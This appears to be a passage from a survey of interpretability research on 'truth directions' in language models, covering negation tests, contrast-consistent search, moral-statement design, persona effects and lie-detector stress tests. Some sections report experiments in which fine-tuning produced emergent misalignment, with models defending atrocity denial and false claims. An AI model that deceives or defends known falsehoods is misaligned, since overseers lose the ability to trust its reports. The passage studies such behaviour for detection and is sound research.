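Researchers now use negation to check other findings. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that made different claims about why people use chatbots. Each copy's activations placed the claims it had been trained on further towards "true" along a direction fitted to ordinary facts and their negations. Familiarity with the claims could also explain this, but it would affect their negations in much the same way, since these contain nearly all the same words. The paper reports that the result was robust to negation.

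### Limits by layer, model and task

Whether a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On negated statements, the probes' AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they worked well by the middle layers. At layer 7, P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and G about 9%. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had done their analysis, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 G explained more than P. The researchers conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a permanent feature of how it represents truth.

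Whether probes generalize to negated statements also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues argue that the earlier failures were due to the models rather than the probing methods. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient criterion. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where the other study found G and P about equally strong, so some of the failures might have disappeared a few layers later.

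Even a probe that handles negation can fail when a statement takes more steps to check. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on simple statements about cities also worked on negations and on two statements joined by "and", but not on claims about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Probes trained on those counting claims reached an AUROC of only about 0.75, and the drop already appeared with lists of three cities. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions generalized well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation helped considerably.

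A model can represent the truth of a negated statement without using that representation. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports that probes decoded the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in six base models, trained only to predict text, and in their further-trained assistant versions. Several of the base models still answered questions about these statements badly, and the further training fixed their answers. The signal in those base models therefore met Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement but not their use requirement, at least for this task.

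### Contrast-consistent search

Negation can also replace labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a probe that would work on questions whose answers people don't know. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

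The probe then assigns each text a probability of being true. If these are q₊ for the "Yes" text and q₋ for the "No" text, training minimizes the average over all questions of

[q₊ − (1 − q₋)]² + [min(q₊, q₋)]².

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that assigns 0.5 to everything also meets this condition, but the other term gives it a loss of 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the loss is zero only when the probabilities are 1 and 0, in either order.

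Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers adjusted for bias towards one answer. Logistic regression, which uses labels, reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so they used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

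Endorsement reverses when the answer does, just as truth does, because people who accept a statement generally reject its negation. This weakens the argument for the method, which is that few properties other than truth reverse in this way. A probe that tracks approval of an act can also satisfy the loss, although adding "not" to a statement about stealing doesn't change what people think of stealing. The table gives the probabilities that two ideal probes would assign to the "Yes" and "No" texts.

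| Question | Probe for truth: Yes, No | Probe for act approval: Yes, No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is stealing wrong? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is stealing right? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Is sharing wrong? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is sharing right? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Both probes have zero loss on every question, but the approval probe gets half of the questions wrong. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property h of the questions. If q₊ = h and q₋ = 1 − h, both terms of the loss are zero.

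The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. Approval of the act by itself shifts the activations of the "Yes" and "No" texts in the same direction, so a linear probe can use it to satisfy the loss only if the model also encodes how approval combines with the answer. Models do seem to encode many such combinations. Kretschmar describes P as one, since it depends on whether the statement is either true or negated, but not both.

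### When an opinion captures the probe

Farquhar and colleagues tested what unsupervised probes learn in practice, mainly using Chinchilla-70B. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They appended "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly, depending on their random initialization.

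In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. The effect also appeared in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, but it was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

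Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may detect only whether two words in the prompt match, which is a simpler explanation than a representation of what Alice believes. The prompt contains "positive" or "negative" once as Alice's opinion and again as the proposed answer. Whether the words match also reverses when the proposed answer does, as the loss requires.

In another experiment, which avoided the repeated word, Alice classified example texts by topic. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, for which she had not yet given an opinion, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would give. The probes performed well on other topics. They differed only in their random starting values, so an experimenter could not have used the loss to tell which ones to trust.

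The consistency requirement may contribute little to CCS's results, since CCS made predictions similar to those of a method based on principal component analysis, which ignores that requirement. Vicidomini's experiment shows how such a method can go wrong with negated statements. When the data contained both polarities, the main direction of variation between paired true and false statements had a cosine of 0.959 with P, the direction that reverses with "not", but only 0.157 with G. An unsupervised method would therefore have found P.

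More recent work applies a polarity-aware form of contrast search to matched safe and harmful sentences. Each sentence appears once with an ending that affirms it and once with one that denies it, which yields four scores per pair. A probe that groups affirmed safe sentences with denied harmful ones can't be relying only on how unpleasant a sentence is. But most people would also endorse the texts in that group, so a probe that detected endorsement would group them the same way.

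### Crossing acts with "right" and "wrong"

Moral statements offer a second way of reversing truth, which is to change the predicate. Let s be +1 if people approve of the act and −1 if they disapprove, and let w be +1 for "right" and −1 for "wrong". For acts that are clearly good or clearly bad, taking ordinary moral judgments as the labels, a statement's truth value is the product

t = s × w.

A statement's truth can be coded as the product of the act's moral value and the predicate's, where +1 stands for good or true and −1 for bad or false. "Stealing from a friend is wrong" has the value (−1) × (−1) = +1, so it is true. "Sharing food with a hungry neighbour is wrong" has the value (+1) × (−1) = −1, so it is false.

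If all four combinations of act and predicate occur equally often, truth (t) is uncorrelated with both approval of the act (s) and the tone of the predicate (w). With each coded as ±1, t × s equals w and t × w equals s, and both average zero. A probe that tracks only act approval, only predicate tone, or any weighted sum of the two therefore has an AUROC of 0.5. For example, a probe that adds them with equal weights gives +2 to "sharing is right", −2 to "stealing is wrong", and 0 to both false statements, so one true statement ranks above both false ones and the other ranks below them.

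Accuracy can be misleading because a threshold between 0 and 2 makes this probe correct on three of the four statements. A probe with 75% accuracy on a crossed moral dataset may therefore contain no information about how the act and the predicate combine. Separate results for each cell would reveal the problem, since the probe would misclassify all statements that call a bad act wrong, such as "stealing is wrong".

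There is another shortcut that four cells can't exclude. The true statements are the ones in which the act and the predicate have matching tones, since a nasty word goes with "wrong" and a nice one with "right". A probe could detect this match, much as a probe on factual statements could detect that Paris goes with France. Adding "not" breaks the link. If p is again −1 for negated statements, truth becomes

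t = s × w × p,

while the match is still s × w.

| Statement | Truth | Act approval | Tone of "right" or "wrong" | Act and predicate match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stealing is wrong. | + | − | − | + |
| Stealing is right. | − | − | + | − |
| Stealing is not wrong. | − | − | − | + |
| Stealing is not right. | + | − | + | − |
| Sharing is right. | + | + | + | + |
| Sharing is wrong. | − | + | − | − |
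| Sharing is not right. | − | + | + | + |
| Sharing is not wrong. | + | + | − | − |

Truth is uncorrelated with each of the other three columns. A probe that detects the match has an AUROC of 1 on the four statements without "not" and 0 on the four with it, like a probe trained only on affirmative statements in the early layers of Llama.

A design that includes "is not wrong" also needs "is not right", even though the latter sounds less natural. With only "right", "wrong" and "not wrong", two of the three predicates are favourable to the act, so truth correlates with act approval at 1/3. Adding "not wrong" alone would therefore bring back the confound that the crossing removed.

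"Not wrong" is also weaker than "right". Whistling is not wrong, but few people would call it right, so the product rule fails for neutral acts. These acts can still serve as an additional test. "Whistling in the garden is wrong" and "Whistling in the garden is not wrong" differ in truth, and hardly anyone has strong feelings about the act. A truth probe should separate the two statements, while a probe for approval of the act should not.

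The dataset also has to separate how people judge an act from how pleasant its description is. "Amputating a soldier's gangrenous leg to save his life" describes a good act unpleasantly, while "Charming a lonely widower into handing over his savings" describes a bad one fairly pleasantly. If half of the good acts and half of the bad acts have unpleasant descriptions, sentiment and approval are uncorrelated as well. This doubles the number of cells from eight to sixteen.

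A model has to combine several signs to evaluate "Stealing is not wrong", so a probe might fail on it because the model itself is confused. Some current models can combine the signs of two sentences. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,000 events in which each prompt gave an assumption and a claim about the same event, and either could be negated. The claim followed from the assumption if both or neither were negated, and contradicted it otherwise. Qwen3-8B was almost always correct in all four combinations, and Phi-4 Mini leaned towards the correct answer on average in each. This task is easier than judging a moral statement, because the prompt supplies everything the model needs. A researcher should therefore check that the model answers the moral statements correctly when asked, and test the probe at several layers, before concluding that the model does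 not represent whether those statements are true.

### How much the wording gives away

A crossed dataset may still contain accidental clues to the labels. Researchers usually check for these by training a classifier on the words alone and seeing how well it predicts the labels. Laubrock ran this check on a different task, deciding whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes on the models' activations separated the two well, but so did classifiers that used only short sequences of words. A high probe score on that task is therefore no evidence that the model represents anything more abstract than style.

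A classifier that adds up a score for each word has an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.56 on the eight moral statements, whatever the scores are, so it does little better than chance at best. A classifier that uses sequences of words might do better, because it can memorize that "stealing is wrong" is true. To prevent this, researchers have to keep all the statements about an act together, in either the training data or the test data.

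Splitting the statements at random can also make the wording look less informative than it is. Suppose that the training data contain "stealing is wrong", which is true, and "stealing is right" and "sharing is wrong", which are false. A classifier that adds up word scores and fits these labels exactly must give "sharing is right" a score of

(−1) + (−1) − (+1) = −3,

although the statement is true. The classifier would then perform below chance on the test data, and a probe would look impressive by comparison. Both Vicidomini and Laubrock kept related texts together when they divided their data.

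Researchers need to be careful about which token they record the activation from. Vicidomini's pairs differed in one word near the end, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". When the sentences ended without a full stop, the activation came from the word that differed, and a direction taken before the model had done any processing had an average AUROC of 0.534. With a full stop after each sentence, the final token was the same in both, and the AUROC was 0.5, which is chance level. In the moral dataset, every statement ends with "right" or "wrong", so recording the activation at a final full stop would likewise keep the predicate's word vector out of the measurement.

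As a different control, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes on its activations for statements about animals. The probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The random network received the same words, so the original result depended on what the model had learned. However, a trained model has also learned which acts people approve of, so this control does not help distinguish truth from approval.

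### Why truth and endorsement stay together

Truth and public endorsement remain perfectly correlated even when acts, predicates and "not" are crossed, because each change of wording that reverses a moral statement's truth label also reverses whether people accept it. In the table of eight statements, an endorsement column would be identical to the truth column.

For factual statements, a researcher can use common misconceptions, which are false but widely endorsed. Negating these misconceptions gives true statements that many people reject. There is no equivalent list of misconceptions for moral statements.

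Statements with the same label differ in how many people endorse them. Nearly everyone agrees that torturing a pet is wrong, while a smaller majority might say so about reading a partner's messages. If a probe's scores rose steadily with the share of people who agree, that would suggest the probe tracks endorsement. But a truth probe's scores might rise in the same way, because a model that learned moral judgments from human writing would probably be more confident about the statements on which people agree. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to change who endorses a statement without changing the statement.

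## Falsehoods that a persona or an invented world endorses

A language model can play a character who accepts claims now known to be false. This changes who endorses a statement without changing its wording or its truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black used historical characters to do this. Charles Darwin in 1882, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, because physicists of his day thought light needed a medium.

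### Truth crossed with a historical persona's endorsement

The table shows the four main categories for Darwin. The aether claim comes from the study, and the other three are illustrations on the same topic.

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True today | Era-true: Light travels faster than sound. | Era-disbelieved: Light needs no medium to cross empty space. |
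| False today | Era-believed: The luminiferous aether transmits light waves. | Era-false: Light takes no time to travel from the Sun to the Earth. |

The researchers used 15 personas. Ten were real people, including Herodotus, Ibn al-Haytham, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon. Five were general types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, an AI model wrote 120 statements per category, half about the persona's field and half about general knowledge of the time.

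The main comparison is between false statements that people in the persona's era believed and false statements that they rejected. The topics match, so a truth probe should score the two sets alike. If the believed statements score higher once the model adopts the persona, either the model now represents them as truer or the probe partly detects endorsement.

Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas by describing the character in a system prompt, putting up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers. They also used Open Character Training, which trains a model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's voice and worldview, and then trains it on in-character self-descriptions. Llama 3.3 70B answered every identity question in character when given the system prompt, and did so 98.4% of the time after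 fine-tuning.

### How far the endorsed falsehoods moved

Before the model adopted a persona, the truth probe gave era-believed and era-false statements nearly the same score. A second probe, trained to tell these two kinds of falsehood apart, was 95.2% accurate, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003).

To compare models, they rescaled each probe's scores:

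calibrated score = (score − mean of false statements) / (mean of true statements − mean of false statements).

On this scale, an average falsehood scores 0 and an average truth scores 1. Fine-tuning Llama on a persona raised the scores of falsehoods believed in the persona's era by only 0.05.

Adopting a persona affected the two kinds of falsehood differently, but mostly by lowering scores. In one layer, the system prompt lowered the scores of era-false statements by 1.88 on the probe's original scale, era-true statements by 1.61 and era-believed statements by 0.91. The endorsed falsehoods rose relative to the other statements because their scores fell less, so this is weak evidence that the model had come to represent them as true.

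Open Character Training had a larger effect. In a late layer of Llama, it raised era-believed statements by 0.201 more than era-false ones on the calibrated scale, while ordinary persona fine-tuning produced no such gap (−0.029). In the character-trained models, truths rejected in the era also scored lower relative to truths accepted then. These models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

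### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, after which 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, up from none. They then probed it with false statements on other topics. Scores on the calibrated scale rose by 0.29 for statements that denied historical atrocities, 0.27 for statements that praised the perpetrators, and 0.01 for false statements about ordinary facts.

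This training also changed the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the directions before and after, compared with about 0.97 for persona fine-tuning. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. When they applied the original probe to the misaligned model as a check, the rise for atrocity denial was even larger, at 0.48.

However, truth and approval coincide in these statements. The researchers' prompt defined the true member of each pair as the "factually correct / morally aligned / good stance". One false item praises Stalin as a great leader, while its true counterpart describes the famines and purges under his rule. If the probe partly detects approval, a model that had come to approve of atrocities would produce the same result without any change in what it represents as true.

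The results by category count against the simplest version of this explanation, a general shift towards approving of bad things. Such a shift should have raised endorsements of violence at least as much as conspiracy theories, which are mostly factual claims. In Llama, false statements endorsing violence rose by only 0.03 and those endorsing crime by 0.07, while conspiracy theories rose by 0.16. The pattern is less clear in Qwen2.5 14B, where endorsements of violence rose by 0.16 and conspiracy theories by 0.18.

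Falsehoods that flatter good people would be a better test. Oskar Schindler saved about 1,200 Jews, so "Oskar Schindler saved fifty thousand Jews" is false but admiring. If misaligned training also raised the scores of such statements, the model would probably have become less accurate about that period in general. If it raised only the scores of falsehoods favourable to the perpetrators, approval would be the better explanation.

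It is unclear how stable emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data and had few consistent internal signatures. In the persona study, however, a model trained on insecure code also showed its largest rise on atrocity denial (0.23), even though only 1.3% of its answers were misaligned.

Another experiment links misalignment to falsehoods that a model states but still represents as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent events, using two sets of answers. One set came from a model told to assert the false version, and the other from a model that had read a coherent account of a world where that version was true. Training on the instructed answers produced more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among the models trained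 on those answers, misalignment rose with the margin by which a truth probe still favoured the real event (r = 0.96).

This seems to conflict with the persona study, in which falsehoods scored as truer on the probe when the model was misaligned. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the facts they had trained on, whereas the persona study tested historical claims unrelated to its medical training data. A model could still represent the bad medical advice as false while its representation of history changed. Testing both kinds of claim in the same model would show whether this happens.

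### Defending a claim and reasoning from it

The persona study also tested how the models behaved after stating a falsehood. The experimenters inserted the claim as the model's own answer and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For instance, they might ask a model that had asserted the aether theory whether light could cross a region with no aether.

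| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise on the truth scale | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 to 0.201, relative to era-false statements | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models fine-tuned on personas defended era-true statements 64.9% of the time and era-false ones 0.5% of the time, so they did not simply give way whenever they were challenged. They also often withdrew an endorsed falsehood while staying in character, which suggests that the low rate of 14.2% isn't due to the models dropping the role.

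The persona models' behaviour agreed to some extent with their probe scores. They defended about 7% of statements one standard deviation below the average probe score and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The misaligned model showed no such relationship within categories, and it also defended ordinary factual errors at high rates. Its defence of atrocity denial is therefore poor evidence that it had come to represent the denial as true. Open Character Training made models about as likely to defend their claims as misaligned training did, but changed the activations less.

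Misaligned training might have had a larger effect only because it used more examples. To test this, the researchers trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace with the same number of examples and the same settings as the medical advice training. Endorsed falsehoods rose by 0.17, compared with 0.44 for atrocity-related falsehoods in the matched misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of its claims, compared with 45.8% for the misaligned model.

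### Objections to the persona results

Era-believed claims may be more plausible than era-false ones, since intelligent people once accepted them. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of claim scored similarly before the model adopted a persona. A plausible falsehood's score might still rise more than an implausible one's when a prompt evokes the past. To check, the researchers replaced each persona's biography with general encyclopedia facts or with biographical facts about the other personas.

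In Llama, era-believed statements gained 0.88 relative to era-false ones with the correct biography, 0.67 with facts about other personas, and 0.33 with encyclopedia facts. So most of the effect did not depend on the particular persona. In Qwen3 8B, only the correct biography produced a gain.

Another weakness of the Llama comparison is that the researchers trained the truth probe on plain text but applied it to chat-formatted text. On ordinary facts in chat format, the probe ranked truths above falsehoods with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but performed at chance at layers 24 to 30. The biography comparison and the link between probe scores and defended claims both used layer 30, so the probe may have been detecting something other than truth in both analyses.

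Another objection is that the statements were in the user's turn, so they appeared as claims made to Darwin rather than by him. A model could represent such a claim as false but represent the same words differently in its own reply. The researchers repeated the scoring with the statements in the model's turn, and the results did not change significantly.

The cosine of −0.003 is weak evidence that the two probes measure different things. Unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, and probes at right angles can still give correlated scores. For example, if one probe uses only the first number in an activation and another uses only the second, their directions are at right angles, but their scores correlate at 0.9 if the two numbers do. Endorsed and rejected falsehoods had similar truth scores, which is better evidence that the truth probe was not detecting endorsement. Researchers would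 have to steer the model with each direction to find out whether it uses them separately.

When Sturgeon and colleagues removed the endorsement direction from the activations of the character-trained models, the advantage of era-believed statements shrank to 61% of its original size in Llama and 78% in Qwen. Endorsement along that one direction therefore explains only part of the effect.

The endorsement probe may also have detected a property of the statements themselves. Era-believed claims are often superseded theories, while era-false ones include invented events, and a probe could learn this difference without representing what Darwin thought. Scoring the same claim under two personas would remove the problem. For example, Darwin would accept the aether claim, but Alan Turing, another of the 15 personas, would reject it.

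### Invented worlds in the training data

The *Social Priors* experiment on chatbot users allows this kind of comparison across models. Kumar and colleagues wrote training documents for four invented worlds and trained one copy of the model on each. In one world, users mostly want to help others. In another, they mostly exploit others. The other two emphasize legitimate self-interest and getting tasks done. Each model's training data therefore endorses the claims of its own world and contradicts those of the other three.

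A comparison of two models and two claims shows why this helps. Let S(m, c) be the truth score that model m gives claim c, and let P and A stand for the prosocial and antisocial worlds. Suppose that each claim has its own baseline, each model has its own overall shift, and endorsement by a model's training data adds e. Then

[S(P, P) − S(P, A)] − [S(A, P) − S(A, A)] = 2e.

The baselines and overall shifts cancel, so a claim's pleasantness or plausibility cannot by itself explain why each model scored its own world's claims as truer than the competing ones.

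The models also acted on what they had learned. The antisocial model attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the others did so for at most 2%. Their estimates of users' motives still differed when a system message warned them that their training had included false information. This persistence fits a belief better than a supposition, which should stop guiding decisions once someone points out that it is false.

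### Premises that should change a sentence's truth

A prompt can also change what a model should conclude, without any training. *Truth-value judgment in language models*, by Schouten and colleagues, measured how truth probes score a sentence after different premises. In one dataset, the premise describes a picture. For example, the premise says that four children are playing in water, and the sentence to judge is "The children are wet." The other dataset uses facts from school science. The prompt labels the premise "correct" or "incorrect."

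The table gives the average probabilities from a logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B, which the researchers had trained on examples with affirmed premises.

| Sentence to judge | Prompt calls the premise correct | Prompt calls the premise incorrect | No premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science, follows from the premise | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Science, contradicts the premise | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
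| Picture, follows from the premise | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Picture, contradicts the premise | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

A model can reasonably treat a premise in two ways. If it accepts the prompt's claims, labeling a supporting premise incorrect should remove its support for the sentence or turn it into evidence against the sentence. If the model relies on its prior knowledge, the label should have no effect. The science results are closer to the first pattern.

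The picture results are harder to explain, because the model can't see the picture and has no knowledge of its own to rely on. The sentence still scored 0.81 after the prompt labeled its supporting premise incorrect. Some of that score may be reasonable, since a description of four children in water could be wrong only about the number of children. A simpler explanation is that the probe partly detects an association between water and wetness, like the association between Paris and France in the negation experiments.

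Irrelevant premises also affected the probe. Schouten and colleagues divided the change caused by an irrelevant premise by the change caused by the relevant one. This ratio would be 0 if the probe ignored irrelevant premises. On the science data, it was 0.58 for unrelated sentences and 0.52 for premises made of random characters.

They also tested whether the model uses the direction when it draws inferences. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" and measured the probability of the next sentence. That probability fell by about ten percentage points if the premise entailed the sentence, and rose if the sentence contradicted the premise. The direction therefore seems to play some part in inference, even though the probe also responds to irrelevant text.

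### What a belief-like signal should do under "suppose that"

Supposing a claim means working out what follows from it without accepting it. A model has to represent what holds within the supposition to answer questions about it, but its representation of the actual world should not change. The table shows how the two signals should respond to "Suppose that the Moon had an atmosphere like the Earth's."

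| Statement | Signal for the model's own view | Signal for what the frame endorses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Moon has an atmosphere like the Earth's. | False | True |
| A shout can carry across the Moon's surface. | False | True |
| The Moon orbits the Earth. | True | True |
| With such an atmosphere, a shout could carry across the Moon's surface. | True | True |

The frame signal should change back when the text returns to reality, for instance with "In fact", while the model's own view should stay the same throughout. Another test would be to replace "Suppose that" with "Astronomers have discovered that". The frame signal should respond to both phrases, but the model's own view should respond only to the reported discovery, and only if the model treats the report as reliable.

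The correct label for a statement about fiction depends on the standard used to judge it. Bao and colleagues distinguish factuality (agreement with the real world) from truth relative to a context. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) counts fictional statements such as "Peter Pan can fly" as true, while *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a statement about the cartoon city of Bikini Bottom as neither true nor false. A probe might fail on one of these datasets merely because it follows the other's convention.

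Role-play can change a factuality signal more than explicit fiction does. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) first told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of each real answer. Simple probes for factuality and ethics both reversed. The researchers then trained a factuality probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to work in both settings.

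Even this probe failed in some role-plays. In one conversation, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The probe came to score wrong answers about chakras as more factual than correct ones, while its scores for answers about general science changed little. In an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth with the side the model was taking. They barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun. The scores thus shifted with the role-play, but after explicit fiction they behaved much as a signal for the model's own view should.

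These scores reversed, whereas Darwin's persona hardly changed the truth scores in Llama. The reason may be that the chakra conversation contained the model's own assertions on the disputed subject, while Darwin's system prompt described him without listing his errors. Lampinen and colleagues also took activations from the model's own answer, but this is a less likely explanation because the Darwin results did not change significantly when the statements moved to the model's turn.

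Results with persuasive prompts support this explanation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts designed to make it accept a specific false claim. Standard truth probes then mostly classified the false claim as true and the true one as false. But the model often abandoned the false claim when the experimenters told it to reason from first principles or had another model argue against the claim. The probes' output apparently reflected what the prompt endorsed.

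Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths across many subjects, and these detected most of the falsehoods. One probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may represent implanted facts somewhat like suppositions. They caution that the difference between implanted falsehoods and truths does not necessarily indicate disbelief, because the training documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary text.

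Whether a model cites the prompt as its source can help distinguish a supposition from a belief. Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in a marked part of the prompt for Qwen3-8B in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026). When the original model used a fact, it almost always mentioned its source. They then trained the model on documents about 10,000 facts, placing the relevant fact in the same marked part before each document. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

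Training also changed the activations. Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in the middle layers. In the original model, these words surfaced more strongly when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. In the trained model, false facts looked like true ones on this measure. The same text can therefore function as a supposition in one model and more like knowledge in another. The change was incomplete, because the trained model was still less likely to maintain a claim under challenge than a model trained on a single fact.

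### Norms that people once endorsed

The moral version of the persona design needs a character like the Roman slave-owner, who endorses norms that most people now reject. The character in the table is an eighteenth-century gentleman who lives by the code of duelling.

| Statement | The gentleman | Most people today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating at cards is wrong. | Accepts | Accept |
| Killing a man in a duel over an insult is wrong. | Rejects | Accept |
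| Refusing a challenge to a duel is wrong. | Accepts | Reject |
| Paying one's gambling debts is wrong. | Rejects | Reject |

The full dataset would also need the versions with "right" and "not", because a probe that detects present-day disapproval of the act would classify all four statements correctly.

With that correction, the experiment could show whether a model's signal matches the gentleman's views or present-day opinion. But the last column still records endorsement, not moral truth. The factual study has a milder form of this problem. Its instructions defined false statements by modern scientific and historical consensus, but physicists can at least test the aether theory by measurement. Historians can't show that killing in duels was wrong just by establishing how many men died. That conclusion also needs a moral premise, such as "An insult does not justify killing", which the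 gentleman rejects.

A researcher can put a premise into the prompt and test only what follows from it. An invented norm is useful here because it can contradict ordinary approval. Given "Suppose that eating yellow food is the only wrong act," the statement "Eating a banana is wrong" is true and "Stealing is wrong" is false. A probe for ordinary approval would misclassify both statements, while a probe for truth under the supposition would classify them correctly. However, the second probe's success would not show which moral premises the model itself accepts.

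Some old moral verdicts rested on factual mistakes, so a researcher can label them using a moral premise that both sides share. A seventeenth-century witch-hunter and a modern reader may agree that people who deliberately destroy their neighbours' crops deserve punishment, but disagree about whether the accused woman destroyed any crops by magic. If the researcher states the shared premise in the dataset, the label on "She deserves punishment for destroying the crops" depends on a fact that the witch-hunter got wrong. The label still needs a moral premise, but the researcher doesn't have to take the modern side in a moral dispute.

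## Test sets in which truth runs against compliance, likelihood and persona belief

A probe meant to detect truth may instead track compliance with instructions, the likelihood of a reply, or the belief of a persona. When researchers train a probe on a model's replies, the true replies are usually also the ones that follow the instructions and the ones the model was most likely to write. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski and colleagues built a test set for each of the three rival properties, in which every false reply has the property and every true reply lacks it. A probe that tracks truth should have an AUROC near 1 on all three sets, while a probe that tracks a rival property should have an AUROC near 0 on the set built for that property.

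### An example from each set

In one item of the compliance set, the model must reply with a single integer in square brackets, and the user asks what 7 + 6 is. The true reply, "(13)", breaks the rule, while the false reply, "[11]", follows it. Other items require round brackets and have "[13]" as the true reply, so bracket shape doesn't predict whether a reply is true.

In the likelihood set, the context makes false answers more likely. The prompt contains 16 finished rounds of a game of yes-or-no questions about numbers, where wrong answers earn a point and right answers earn nothing. From the fifth round on, every answer shown is wrong. In round 17 the user asks whether 11 is a prime number, and the researchers compare the true reply "Yes" with the false reply "No". The false reply was more likely in every pair. Its log probability averaged −0.001, close to certainty, compared with −4.383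 for the true reply.

In the persona-belief set, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 and rejects 42. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with Nora's view, so neither answer breaks an instruction. The two replies are worded identically except for the value, which is 42 in the true reply and 13 in the false one.

In the likelihood set, each round of the game also prints a "factual assessment" of the question, which is "Yes" in the last round. A probe could therefore score well by detecting that the reply repeats this word, much as the probes in the experiments with Alice may have detected matching words. A low score on this set is informative, but a high score is weaker evidence that the probe tracks truth.

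### The shared-persona control

Von Klinski and colleagues also tested how probes behave when a model says false things in character. They wrote prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, the assistant said it was real and the conspiracy theorist said the government had faked it. The models wrote these falsehoods themselves, whereas in the Darwin study the experimenters put statements to the historical personas.

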